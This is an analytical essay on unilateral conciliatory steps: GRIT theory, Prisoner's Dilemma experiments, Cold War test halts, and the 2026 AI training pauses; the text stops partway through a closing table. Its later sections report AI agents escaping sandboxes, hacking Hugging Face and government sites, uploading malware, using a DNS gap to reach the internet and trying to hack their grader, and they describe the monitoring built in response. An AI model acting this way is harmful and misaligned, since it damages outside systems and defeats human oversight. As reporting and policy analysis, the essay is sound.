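Trust alone does not produce a reply. Suppose that matching a step would cost the rival c, and would bring it a direct benefit b, such as money saved or less radioactive fallout. The sender's continued restraint is worth V to the rival. Let p₁ be the probability that the sender continues if the rival matches the step, and p₀ the probability that it continues if the rival does nothing. A self-interested rival replies if

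b + (p₁ − p₀)V > c.

Say that V is 200, c is 60 and b is zero. The gain from replying then depends on how the rival interprets the restraint:

| The rival's view of the sender | p₁ | p₀ | Gain from replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, but will stop holding back if nobody joins in | 0.8 | 0.3 | 100 |
| Sincere, and will hold back whatever happens | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Weak, and unable to resume | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
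| Strategic, and will resume when it suits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The rival replies only in the top row. It has no reason to reply to a sender that would hold back regardless, one that has run out of money, or one that is faking restraint, because its reply would not change what any of them does. A sender that tries hard to prove its sincerity may therefore get no reply if it also convinces the rival that its restraint is unconditional.

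Rivals are rarely certain which kind of sender they face. With these figures, a rival will reply only if it thinks the top row is more than 60% likely. If it would gain 40 directly from taking the step, the threshold falls to 20%, so a rival that already has some reason to stop needs much less trust. The sender can also increase this direct benefit, b, by convincing the rival that the activity is dangerous to whoever carries it out.

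### Unconditional kindness in the laboratory

Psychologists began testing these ideas in the 1950s, mostly with a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. Each player therefore does better in any single round by refusing to cooperate, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse.

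Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965), in *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games*, used a harsher game in which two players competed to send messages through a shared channel and could give each other electric shocks. One player was secretly a computer that played as a pacifist, asking for a fair share of the channel and refusing to use the shocks. Most people took advantage of it, including some who had not planned to at the start.

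Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, compared unconditional kindness with alternatives. Their 192 players, recruited from a teachers' college and an actors' union in New York, played for pennies in six versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players believed they faced another participant, but for most of the session they faced one of three fixed programs. One always cooperated, one never did, and the third cooperated in the first round and then copied the player's previous move.

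People generally cooperated most with the program that copied them. Keiffer and Deutsch also counted how often people refused to cooperate when they expected their partner to cooperate, which is a fair definition of exploitation. In five of the six versions, people did this most to the partner that always cooperated and least to the one that copied them. The sixth version presented the payoffs in a way that encouraged cooperation from the start, and the unconditional cooperator did best there. Keiffer and Deutsch thought this partner had rewarded and strengthened a habit people already had. So unconditional restraint may work on a rival already inclined to hold back.

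The sample was small for such a complicated design, with only six players or groups for each combination of game and program. Keiffer and Deutsch had planned to use all 120 rounds but analysed only the first 30, because people carried over their experience of one partner to the next, even though the experimenters had told them each partner would be new. A government that tries to reassure a rival may likewise face suspicion caused by someone else's behaviour.

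Retaliation may not be the only way to prevent exploitation. In a related experiment that Keiffer and Deutsch describe, the most successful partner made sure that people who failed to cooperate gained nothing by it, without punishing them. This is close to Osgood's idea of resisting only enough to restore the earlier position.

Reychler (1979), in *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution*, varied eight conditions, which together accounted for more than half of the variation in how a pacifist's opponents behaved. People exploited the pacifist less when they felt close to the pacifist, knew the pacifist's intentions, had to justify their own conduct afterwards, or played in front of a third party that was not neutral. Rival governments are seldom close, but the side showing restraint can explain its intentions, and a legislature or the press can make leaders justify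 ignoring them.

### Tests of graduated steps

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold spent years testing Osgood's method directly. In Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, 32 groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against one of four programmed strategies:

| Strategy | What the programmed partner did |
|---|---|
| GRIT | Stated its general intention, announced its choices, and retaliated to some extent when exploited |
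| Deceitful | Made announcements, but used them to gain an advantage |
| Tit-for-tat | Copied the player's last choice and said nothing |
| Control | Cooperated half the time |

GRIT produced more cooperation than any other strategy, from both groups and individuals. It did better than silent tit-for-tat, so a sender may benefit from explaining its actions as well as responding to the rival's. The poor result for deceitful announcements suggests that explanations help only if the sender's conduct matches them. However, GRIT differed from tit-for-tat in several ways, and the experiment can't show which mattered.

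In the last ten rounds, all four partners cooperated every time without announcing it, and GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end. Perhaps GRIT had only sped up cooperation that steady good behaviour would have produced anyway. Or people who had learned to trust the announcements may have cooperated less once these stopped. Either way, ten rounds of consistent cooperation were enough to make up for a partner's earlier deceit, though rival governments may not forgive so easily.

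Lindskold also reviewed the existing laboratory research in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978 and concluded that it generally supported Osgood's rules. But much of this research tested one rule at a time, and Osgood intended the rules to work together.

These games are a reasonable guide to how people respond to a stranger whose moves they can see. The players knew the payoffs, learned immediately what their partner had done and could lose only a few dollars. Keiffer and Deutsch also told players to make as much money as they could, which probably encouraged exploitation. A government may wait months to learn whether its rival has kept its word, and may lose a war if it makes a mistake. It also has to satisfy allies, generals and voters.

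Public opinion can matter on both sides. Quek and Ni ran experiments on apologies between Japan and China, and found that the Chinese government's reaction affected both Chinese support for conciliation and Japanese support for apologising. So a government that responds to a rival's gesture with contempt can make it harder for the rival to offer another. Laboratory experiments with a programmed partner miss this effect, because the partner continues its series of steps regardless of public opinion.

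### Six steps between rival states

Governments have taken many unilateral steps since the 1950s. For six well-known ones, we can compare what the government said, how its rivals explained the step, and what those rivals did in response.

| Step | Stated reason | Motive that rivals attributed | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, March 1958: halts nuclear tests | To begin a general end to testing | Propaganda, timed to follow its own tests and precede American ones | Dismissed at first; a joint halt from November 1958 to September 1961 |
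| United States, June 1963: no atmospheric tests while others refrain | To show good faith in talks on a test ban | Moscow largely accepted that Kennedy meant it; Beijing saw a fraud | Halt to bomber production announced within days; treaty signed in August |
| Soviet Union, August 1985: halts all nuclear tests | To set an example and slow the arms race | Propaganda, after an intensive series of tests | The United States kept testing; Moscow resumed in February 1987 |
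| Soviet Union, December 1988: cuts 500,000 troops | To move to a purely defensive force | Economic need, and a wish to divide NATO | American proposal for joint cuts in May 1989; treaty in November 1990 |
| United States, September 1991: withdraws most short-range nuclear weapons | To reduce nuclear dangers as the Soviet Union changed | Little public suspicion from Moscow | Similar Soviet withdrawals announced eight days later |
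| United States, April 2022: no destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles | To prevent debris that endangers satellites and astronauts | An attempt to keep weapons it had already tested | Over 30 other states made the pledge; Russia and China refused |

The Soviet Union halted its nuclear tests in 1958, just as the United States was about to begin a large series in the Pacific. President Eisenhower called the halt a gimmick, but in private his advisers had taken it more seriously. They had learned that an announcement was coming, and a week before it Dulles suggested that Eisenhower act first by promising to stop testing after the American series. Defence and atomic energy officials objected, and Dulles dropped the idea.

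In August 1958, after scientists from both blocs had agreed in Geneva on how to detect tests, Eisenhower made nearly the offer that Dulles had wanted. The United States would stop testing for a year once negotiations began on 31 October, if the Soviet Union also refrained. The Soviet Union had meanwhile cited the American tests as grounds for resuming its own, and it exploded two more devices in the first days of November. Eisenhower kept the halt in place, and the three nuclear powers then refrained from testing for almost three years without a signed agreement. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume. Its first explosion came within days and some fifty more followed that autumn, so it had evidently been preparing for some time. Americans who had accepted the moratorium felt cheated, and Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet announcement.

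Kennedy's halt in June 1963 applied only to atmospheric tests, and only while other states also refrained. Five days later, Khrushchev ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, and within ten days the two governments had agreed on a direct communications link. The treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water followed in August. Bunn adds that the two sides also made matching cuts to their defence budgets, production of nuclear material for weapons, and front-line troops in Central Europe.

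### Two test halts with opposite results

Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium resembled Kennedy's. Each leader publicly announced his halt soon after completing a series of tests and invited his rival to join. Gorbachev arguably did more to prove his sincerity. He also stopped underground tests, extended the halt several times without a reply, and in 1986 let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The United States conducted more than twenty tests during the 18 months that his moratorium lasted.

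Matching the step meant giving up much less for the Soviet Union in 1963 than it would have for the United States in 1985. In 1963 the Soviet Union had also just finished testing in the atmosphere, and could continue underground. In 1985 the United States would have had to stop testing altogether while it was developing new warheads and studying nuclear-powered lasers for missile defence. The Reagan administration said openly that it needed tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. It also doubted that it could verify a complete ban, but the instruments in Kazakhstan did not change its policy. In the formula, c was high, and Washington gave V a low value because it believed the Soviet Union had already done the tests it needed.

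Gorbachev's halt did influence other Americans. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funds for all but the smallest nuclear tests if the Soviet Union continued not to test, though it dropped the measure before the president's summit with Gorbachev that October. The Soviet Union lost about a year and a half of testing, but there is no sign that this gave the United States a decisive advantage, so the step was at least small enough to be safe.

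In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another halt to testing, for one year. This time Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests within a year, and President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed the law. The United States has not held a nuclear explosive test since September 1992. The Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime, so far fewer Americans thought new warheads were worth having, which made this halt easier to match than the earlier one.

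The 1958 nuclear test moratorium also fits this pattern. The United States refused to match the Soviet halt before its own Pacific tests but agreed to stop testing once they were over, although nothing had happened in those few months to make American leaders think much better of Khrushchev.

### Other explanations for the successes

Private talks may explain some of the replies. In the months before Kennedy's speech, Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, carried messages between him and Khrushchev, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, pressed Khrushchev to receive their envoys. Khrushchev agreed shortly before the speech, in which Kennedy announced the coming talks in Moscow. Work on the test ban was therefore well under way before Kennedy took his unilateral step, which weakens the case that the speech caused what followed. But the private contacts probably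 helped make the speech believable, because Khrushchev already knew what kind of reply Kennedy wanted and that Kennedy could accept it.

Historians also disagree about whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn says that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood found a copy listed in Kennedy's papers, but she notes that a man in Ann Arbor had sent it, so Kennedy may never have read it. McGeorge Bundy, who was well placed to know as Kennedy's national security adviser, recalled in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The episode is therefore evidence that an announced, conditional step can draw a reply, but it hardly tested the complete method.

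Economic pressure helps explain why Gorbachev cut troops in 1988, but it is less useful for explaining the American response. He had told the Politburo privately that his reforms could not succeed if the army stayed as it was. The cut was also politically risky. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, left his post on the day of the announcement, reportedly because he opposed unilateral reductions. Bowen's argument about domestic risks implies that this risk should have impressed American officials. Yet in January 1989 the new national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that Gorbachev might be trying to cause trouble within the Western alliance, and the Bush administration spent months on a policy review.

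In May, Bush proposed that both superpowers reduce their troops in Europe to 275,000 each. West Germans had become enthusiastic about Gorbachev, and Bush's allies were pressing him not to look passive, so he may have been responding more to them than to Moscow. But Bush still responded, and Osgood meant his announcements to reach the public as well as governments.

In 1991 the United States withdrew short-range weapons that had lost most of their purpose. Many of the missiles and artillery shells in West Germany could have reached only German, Polish or Czechoslovak territory, and Germany had since united and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. Bush also worried that the Soviet Union would lose control of its own short-range weapons after the failed coup in August, and he cared more about getting a Soviet reply than about keeping the American weapons. Gorbachev had similar fears, so each side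 gained directly from its own step. Bush telephoned Gorbachev on the day of the speech to explain it.

Neither country inspected the other's withdrawals in 1991, so verification was not essential for getting a reply. In 1985 the Soviet Union had offered some verification and received no reply. But the lack of verification in 1991 left a dispute that lasted for decades. American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its part, and they had no agreed means of checking.

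Others learn less about a sender's motives from a step that requires little sacrifice, as signalling theory implies. But nearly all of the steps that drew a reply were also easy for the rival to match, and this seems to have mattered more. Small steps also achieved less. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, neither side in 1963 gave up anything that would have closed off its future options. Both continued testing underground for decades, and governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996. Wagner warns that a partial relaxation can also make a conflict more tolerable and so reduce the pressure to settle it.

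The exchange of 1963 also slowed down because, to Washington's surprise, the Soviet Union began to offer initiatives of its own, according to a study by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly. The United States then had to reciprocate or spoil the new mood. West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, an election year was approaching, and the administration did not want further accommodation. A government that invites replies should decide beforehand how many it is prepared to answer.

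### The gestures that nobody remembers

Histories of GRIT often discuss 1963 and sometimes 1991, but they seldom mention October 1979, when Leonid Brezhnev announced that he would withdraw 20,000 troops and 1,000 tanks from East Germany. NATO governments saw this as an attempt to stop them from stationing new missiles in Europe, and they approved the missiles two months later. In August 1983, Yuri Andropov promised that the Soviet Union would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. Two years later, the United States destroyed a satellite in a test, and Congress then banned further tests against objects in space.

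Small steps that invite a reply will look more effective than they are if people forget the failures. Suppose governments take 100 such steps and rivals answer 20 of them. If historians remember 90% of the answered steps but only 20% of the others, they will count 18 successes and 16 failures, and will conclude that the method works more than half the time, when the true rate is one in five.

No complete list of unilateral gestures exists, so nobody can give a trustworthy success rate. Even the true rate would not show how many replies the gestures caused, since some rivals would have taken the same step anyway. But counting only replies from the rival government misses cases such as those in 1983 and 1986, when a Soviet gesture influenced Congress. Comparisons between similar steps, such as the test halts of 1963 and 1985, are more useful because they don't depend on a success rate.

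### When rivals answered

The clearest condition for a reply is that the rival could match the step with little sacrifice at that moment. The Soviet Union could do so in 1963 and 1991, and the United States could in late 1958, but not in early 1958 or in 1985. The 1988 case falls in between, because reducing troops would save the United States money but unsettle some of its allies.

The anti-satellite pledge of 2022 does not fit this explanation well. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites five months earlier, and China had done the same in 2007, so both already had working weapons and could have given up further destructive tests with little technical loss. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a United Nations resolution calling for the same commitment. Russia and China were among the nine that voted against it.

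Their objections were partly about what the pledge left out. It allowed the United States to keep, develop and deploy such missiles, while Russia and China had long wanted a treaty against weapons in space. Accepting a narrower American rule would have weakened their case. Kennedy had also promised to refrain only while others did, but the 2022 pledge had no such condition. Russia and China would get the same American restraint whether or not they replied, so p₁ − p₀ was close to zero. The American government mainly wanted to establish a norm, and an unconditional promise suited that purpose. Dozens of countries that had never destroyed a satellite, and had no plans to, found it easy to join.

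A second condition is that the rival expects its reply to affect what the sender does next. Gorbachev met it in 1985 by saying repeatedly that he could not hold back forever, but he could not reduce what Washington would give up by replying in kind. The condition also fits the experiments, in which people exploited partners that cooperated regardless but cooperated with partners that responded to them.

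Private contact probably helped as well. In 1958 the scientists' agreement came before Eisenhower's offer. In 1963 the leaders had exchanged messages before the step, and in 1991 they spoke on the day of the step. But Washington and Moscow were also in regular contact in 1985, so contact was not enough when the rival did not want to stop.

A favourable opinion of the sender seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Eisenhower joined a halt he had called a gimmick, and Bush proposed matching cuts within months of his adviser's warning about Gorbachev. Distrust may have delayed both replies without preventing them. There are only six cases, all famous and all involving the United States, so these conditions are better treated as a checklist for a sender than as laws.

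Rivals also needed time to reply. Khrushchev's order on bombers came after five days and Gorbachev's 1991 reply after eight, but Eisenhower's 1958 offer came after nearly five months and Bush's 1989 offer after almost six. OpenAI's September 2026 pause ended about a week after the company announced it, so only the quickest of these replies would have come in time.

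## The training pauses of 2026 and how rival developers answered

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their training twice. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed a call to slow the industry down. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited a rival's restraint as its reason for stopping or postponing training, so the evidence that any developer was responding to another is mostly the timing of these events.

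### When the first pause happened

The sequence began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, although nobody had told them to target it.

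News reports disagree about when OpenAI first halted work in response. Condon says July, and others say August. OpenAI's statement of 18 August explains the disagreement, because it describes two stops. Immediately after the incident, the company halted inference (running a model rather than adjusting it) in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece. The other stop was the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave no dates for it but described it in the past tense. If the pause had ended by 18 August, it began by 4 August.

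So "the August pause" refers to the pause that the public heard about in August. Condon's July date is also defensible, because a model has to attempt tasks before a grader can score it, so halting inference on coding tasks halts a good deal of reinforcement learning.

The dates also suggest that the Hugging Face attack was the main cause of the pause. OpenAI cited both the attack and early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, but it didn't reach its formal view of Astra until 7 August, when the pause had probably already begun. Preliminary results may still have contributed.

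### Four stops compared

| Stop | What stopped | What continued | Reason given | Cost claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | Some inference with tools; two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run, for longer | Smaller training runs; products; preparations to release Astra | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | "Great cost and delays" |
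| Anthropic, reported 2 September | Non-essential training; changes to some reinforcement learning environments | Other training; products | Its own models' escapes during security tests | About 150 product engineers moved to safety and reliability work |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | ChatGPT and the paid interface for programmers | An agent's escape to the internet | One abandoned training run and up to 11 days |
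| Anthropic, November to January at the earliest | The start of pretraining for its next frontier model | Current models; other research | A wish for a higher standard, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks; more than 100 technical staff moved |

Nearly every entry in the last column comes from the company that paused training. Outsiders could see which products stayed on sale, but not how many chips sat idle or how long a later model was delayed.

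OpenAI did publish one figure that outsiders can use. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the inference it covers. If 70% of the work in a reinforcement learning run is inference, monitoring adds 14% to the computing the run needs, and a company with a fixed number of chips can do about 12% less training. Over a year, that is roughly 45 days of lost work, about three times as much as the two-week pause. The Next Web was right to put the 20% figure in its headline, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The figure is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company said the overhead varies a lot between workloads. Still, a rival judging how much OpenAI had given up should have paid more attention to the monitoring than to the pause.

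### From Anthropic's partial pause to Amodei's call

By 2 September the press was reporting that Anthropic had also paused some training, although a few days before OpenAI's disclosure it had argued that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic had its own reasons for pausing. According to 北京商报, its review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs had found three incidents in which its models reached real systems because a testing partner had misconfigured the test environment. In one, a model uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

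By 10 September OpenAI had published a policy page promising to work with other laboratories on standards and to press for international ways of "determining when and how development should slow or stop". On 11 September the press reported Sam Altman's remarks to staff about a coordinated pause. Siddiqui noted that OpenAI might struggle to get its competitors to agree.

The next day, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should be developed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that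 within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

Amodei thought proposals to pause in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous agents from the weak models of the time. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers have something to study. He believed that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the danger.

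His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of its rivals. The essay stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

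*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with the essay within hours. It is unclear what they had agreed to, because the only step with a date and a named company was Anthropic's own, and the other two depended on governments. Endorsing the essay therefore did not oblige anyone to change a training schedule.

The endorsers also had different amounts to gain. Musk's xAI was behind the leaders and would benefit if they slowed down. OpenAI was losing ground commercially to Anthropic. Hassabis had already suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, so he could support a coordinated slowdown while continuing development in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race, had two profitable quarters behind it and was approaching a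 share sale. If every company slows by the same proportion, the leader stays in front. Karpf was willing to accept that the concern was genuine but still did not want Amodei to set the pace.

### The eleven days in September

OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September and gave an escape on 20 September as the trigger. Hours before the announcement, it had disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on government websites. Those incidents dated from the summer, but readers could easily connect them to the pause because the disclosure came so close to it.

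An agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is acceptably safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026).

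OpenAI stopped that run and says it "subsequently" decided to pause the other work. So the full pause may have lasted less than the eleven days between 20 September and 1 October, possibly as little as about six.

The escape also tested the safeguards OpenAI had added during its first pause. In August the company had promised an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. The alarm went off within 15 minutes, 北京商报 reported, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. However, the new network isolation, which the August statement had also described, failed. OpenAI then blocked the gap at two separate layers and decided never to restart the affected run, even though the training had already penalised this kind of escape. It would begin a new run with more measures to correct the model's behaviour.

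Abandoning a training run is harder to explain as a publicity stunt than pausing one for a week, because the company loses the work. But nobody outside the company knows how far the run had got, so the lost work may have been worth very little.

On 28 September, with the pause still on, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it described complete safety cases as an aspiration. Training resumed three days later. OpenAI had promised to resume only with additional safeguards, but outsiders had to take its word for seven weeks, until it published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. Even then, they had only OpenAI's description of the safeguards and no inspection. Frontier training now ran without live internet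 access. If monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, the job would stop automatically, and staff could halt a job's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞.

### Six weeks of pretraining

Anthropic's second step was to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei disclosed the delay on 30 November. No accident had prompted it. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The company would extend the delay if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

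He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures the description is fair, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks of the previous year's.

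But the delay applied only to one model's pretraining, and the company's other research continued, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) noted. The sum is therefore wrong to assume that progress stopped for six weeks. In a reply to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the true delay could be close to zero.

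Another commenter replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. That argument is reasonable if the pause was an outright lie but weaker if it was only conveniently timed, since staff may honestly disagree about when a run would otherwise have started. The evaluators Anthropic had let in by then could say whether the chips and data were ready in November, which would be better evidence than Amodei's adjective.

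The staff transfers are better evidence. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees who had been working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. Their work advances frontier models, whereas the 150 employees moved in the summer were product engineers. A company in its normal cycle would have had no obvious reason to reassign them.

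Most of Amodei's second essay calls for laws on five matters: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a power to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. The speed limit would make every developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*), roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei wanted the law to require.

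Amodei rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended this position with rough numbers. He argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when someone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

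It ceases to be one if rivals are likely enough to follow. Say that a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%, and that rivals follow a unilateral stop with probability r. Stopping is better when

0.9r + 0.6(1 − r) > 0.8,

which requires r to be above two thirds. Nothing in the autumn of 2026 suggested odds like that. The more serious trouble with the argument is that every laboratory can put its own name in the favourable place. If each believes that it is the careful one, each concludes that it must not stop first, and they can't all be right.

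In a related complaint, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to copy its racing as well as its safety practices. Amodei claimed that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz judged that it sometimes does the right thing despite the sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

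### The suspected motives against the record

A shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for OpenAI's first pause. The shortage that led it to freeze ChatGPT Pro subscriptions came from demand for Astra, which it released in early September, weeks after that pause. The shortage is a better explanation for the September pause, since idle training chips could have served customers. But if OpenAI had only wanted the chips, it could have reassigned them without disclosing that an agent had gotten past its network controls.

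The theory that OpenAI was hiding a failed training run is harder to rule out. Some commenters raised it in August, citing recent departures of managers but no direct evidence. Astra's strength doesn't rule it out, because Altman had said that the delay would affect later models. In September a run did fail, and OpenAI announced it. A run that teaches a model to evade its restrictions is both disappointing and dangerous, so the explanations that it went badly and that it frightened OpenAI are compatible.

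OpenAI was under commercial strain. 刘 reported that its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed that OpenAI wasn't catching up. A company that is behind and losing money has reason to want everyone to slow down, but it risks falling further behind if it slows down alone. The strain therefore makes OpenAI's unilateral pauses somewhat more credible and its support for a joint pause somewhat less credible.

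Weakness is a poor explanation for Anthropic's delay, and the company's critics mostly suspected strategy. Trent described existential risk as the company's marketing department and thought that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". The timing is ambiguous. Amodei disclosed the delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, which was late if he wanted it to help sell the shares but convenient if he feared it would put buyers off. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so if shareholders expected the delay to cost the company money, other news outweighed that concern.

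The first three stops are best explained by alarm after real incidents. Each followed an escape by the company's own models, and each company's measures addressed what had gone wrong. The alarm was limited, however. OpenAI resumed once it had repaired the specific flaw, as a company would if it feared another breach more than it feared the next model. Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the four that a developer chose without an accident prompting it. That makes it the best evidence of a more general fear, but also the one whose motives are easiest to doubt.

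### Imitation or the same bad summer

Anthropic paused some training about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that it had done so, but the timing is only weak evidence that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI. Both companies had seen their models attack outsiders in July, and in early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the latest models from both had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test. Suppose Anthropic had a 0.3 probability of pausing some training in those two weeks because of its own incidents alone, and a 0.5 probability if OpenAI's example was also influencing it. Observing the pause would then multiply the odds that OpenAI influenced Anthropic by only five thirds.

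The September sequence is even less like an exchange. OpenAI paused a training run eight days after Amodei's essay, but it did so because an agent escaped, and it would presumably have paused even if he had written nothing. The discussion of slowing down also predated his essay. OpenAI had already published its policy page, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for slowdowns at about the time of Astra's release, according to Outlook Business. The phrase "pacing the frontier" came from an open letter that AI company employees had signed in July.

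Embedded evaluators are the rival measure most likely to have been a reply to Anthropic, because OpenAI's plan closely resembles what Anthropic had done and no accident had required this particular measure. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They would work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, with agreed procedures for talking to employees and settling disputes. OpenAI also deserves credit for choosing Transluce, which had said in September that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

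In the meantime, the White House had recommended similar steps to the whole industry, so OpenAI may have been responding to that. Amodei described another way such practices spread. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take an interest in it. Mowshowitz objected that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them.

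Anthropic may have delayed partly because of OpenAI's troubles, without meaning the delay as a reply to them. Dearnaley observed that OpenAI had already lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn. On this account, OpenAI's restraint let Anthropic give up several weeks and keep its relative position, though neither company had intended a bargain.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Coverage of the pauses named only OpenAI and Anthropic as having halted anything for safety. Hassabis and Musk endorsed the call in September. Trent's list of endorsers did not include Meta.

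All three companies have delayed models for more ordinary reasons. The Information reported in December 2023 that Google had postponed launch events for its Gemini model because it struggled with some questions in languages other than English. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta was holding back its largest model, Behemoth, because engineers could not improve it enough. Musk promised xAI's Grok 5 for the end of 2025 and then moved it to early 2026. Because such delays are common, if one of these companies had quietly slowed down out of respect for OpenAI's restraint, its rivals would have assumed that its model was disappointing. A developer that slows down in reply to a rival's restraint therefore has to explain why for others to recognise the reply.

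It is equally hard to tell whether anyone exploited the pauses. Developers were already training as fast as their chips allowed, so a rival that wanted to take advantage could hardly speed up, and would look the same as one that ignored the pause. A gain made in September might not appear in a product for months. Attempts to win customers and staff would be more visible, but rivals had little opening because OpenAI stayed in the market and its releases showed no sign of a slowdown. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing that its largest run was on hold, OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, which rated Astra as the company's first model with a Critical level of hacking ability and set out the safeguards for its release. Astra was on sale within days.

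### Measured against Osgood's rules

Charles Osgood wanted a government to announce each small step in advance and invite the other side to match it. Few of the steps taken in 2026 meet that description.

| Step | Announced beforehand | Invited rivals to match it |
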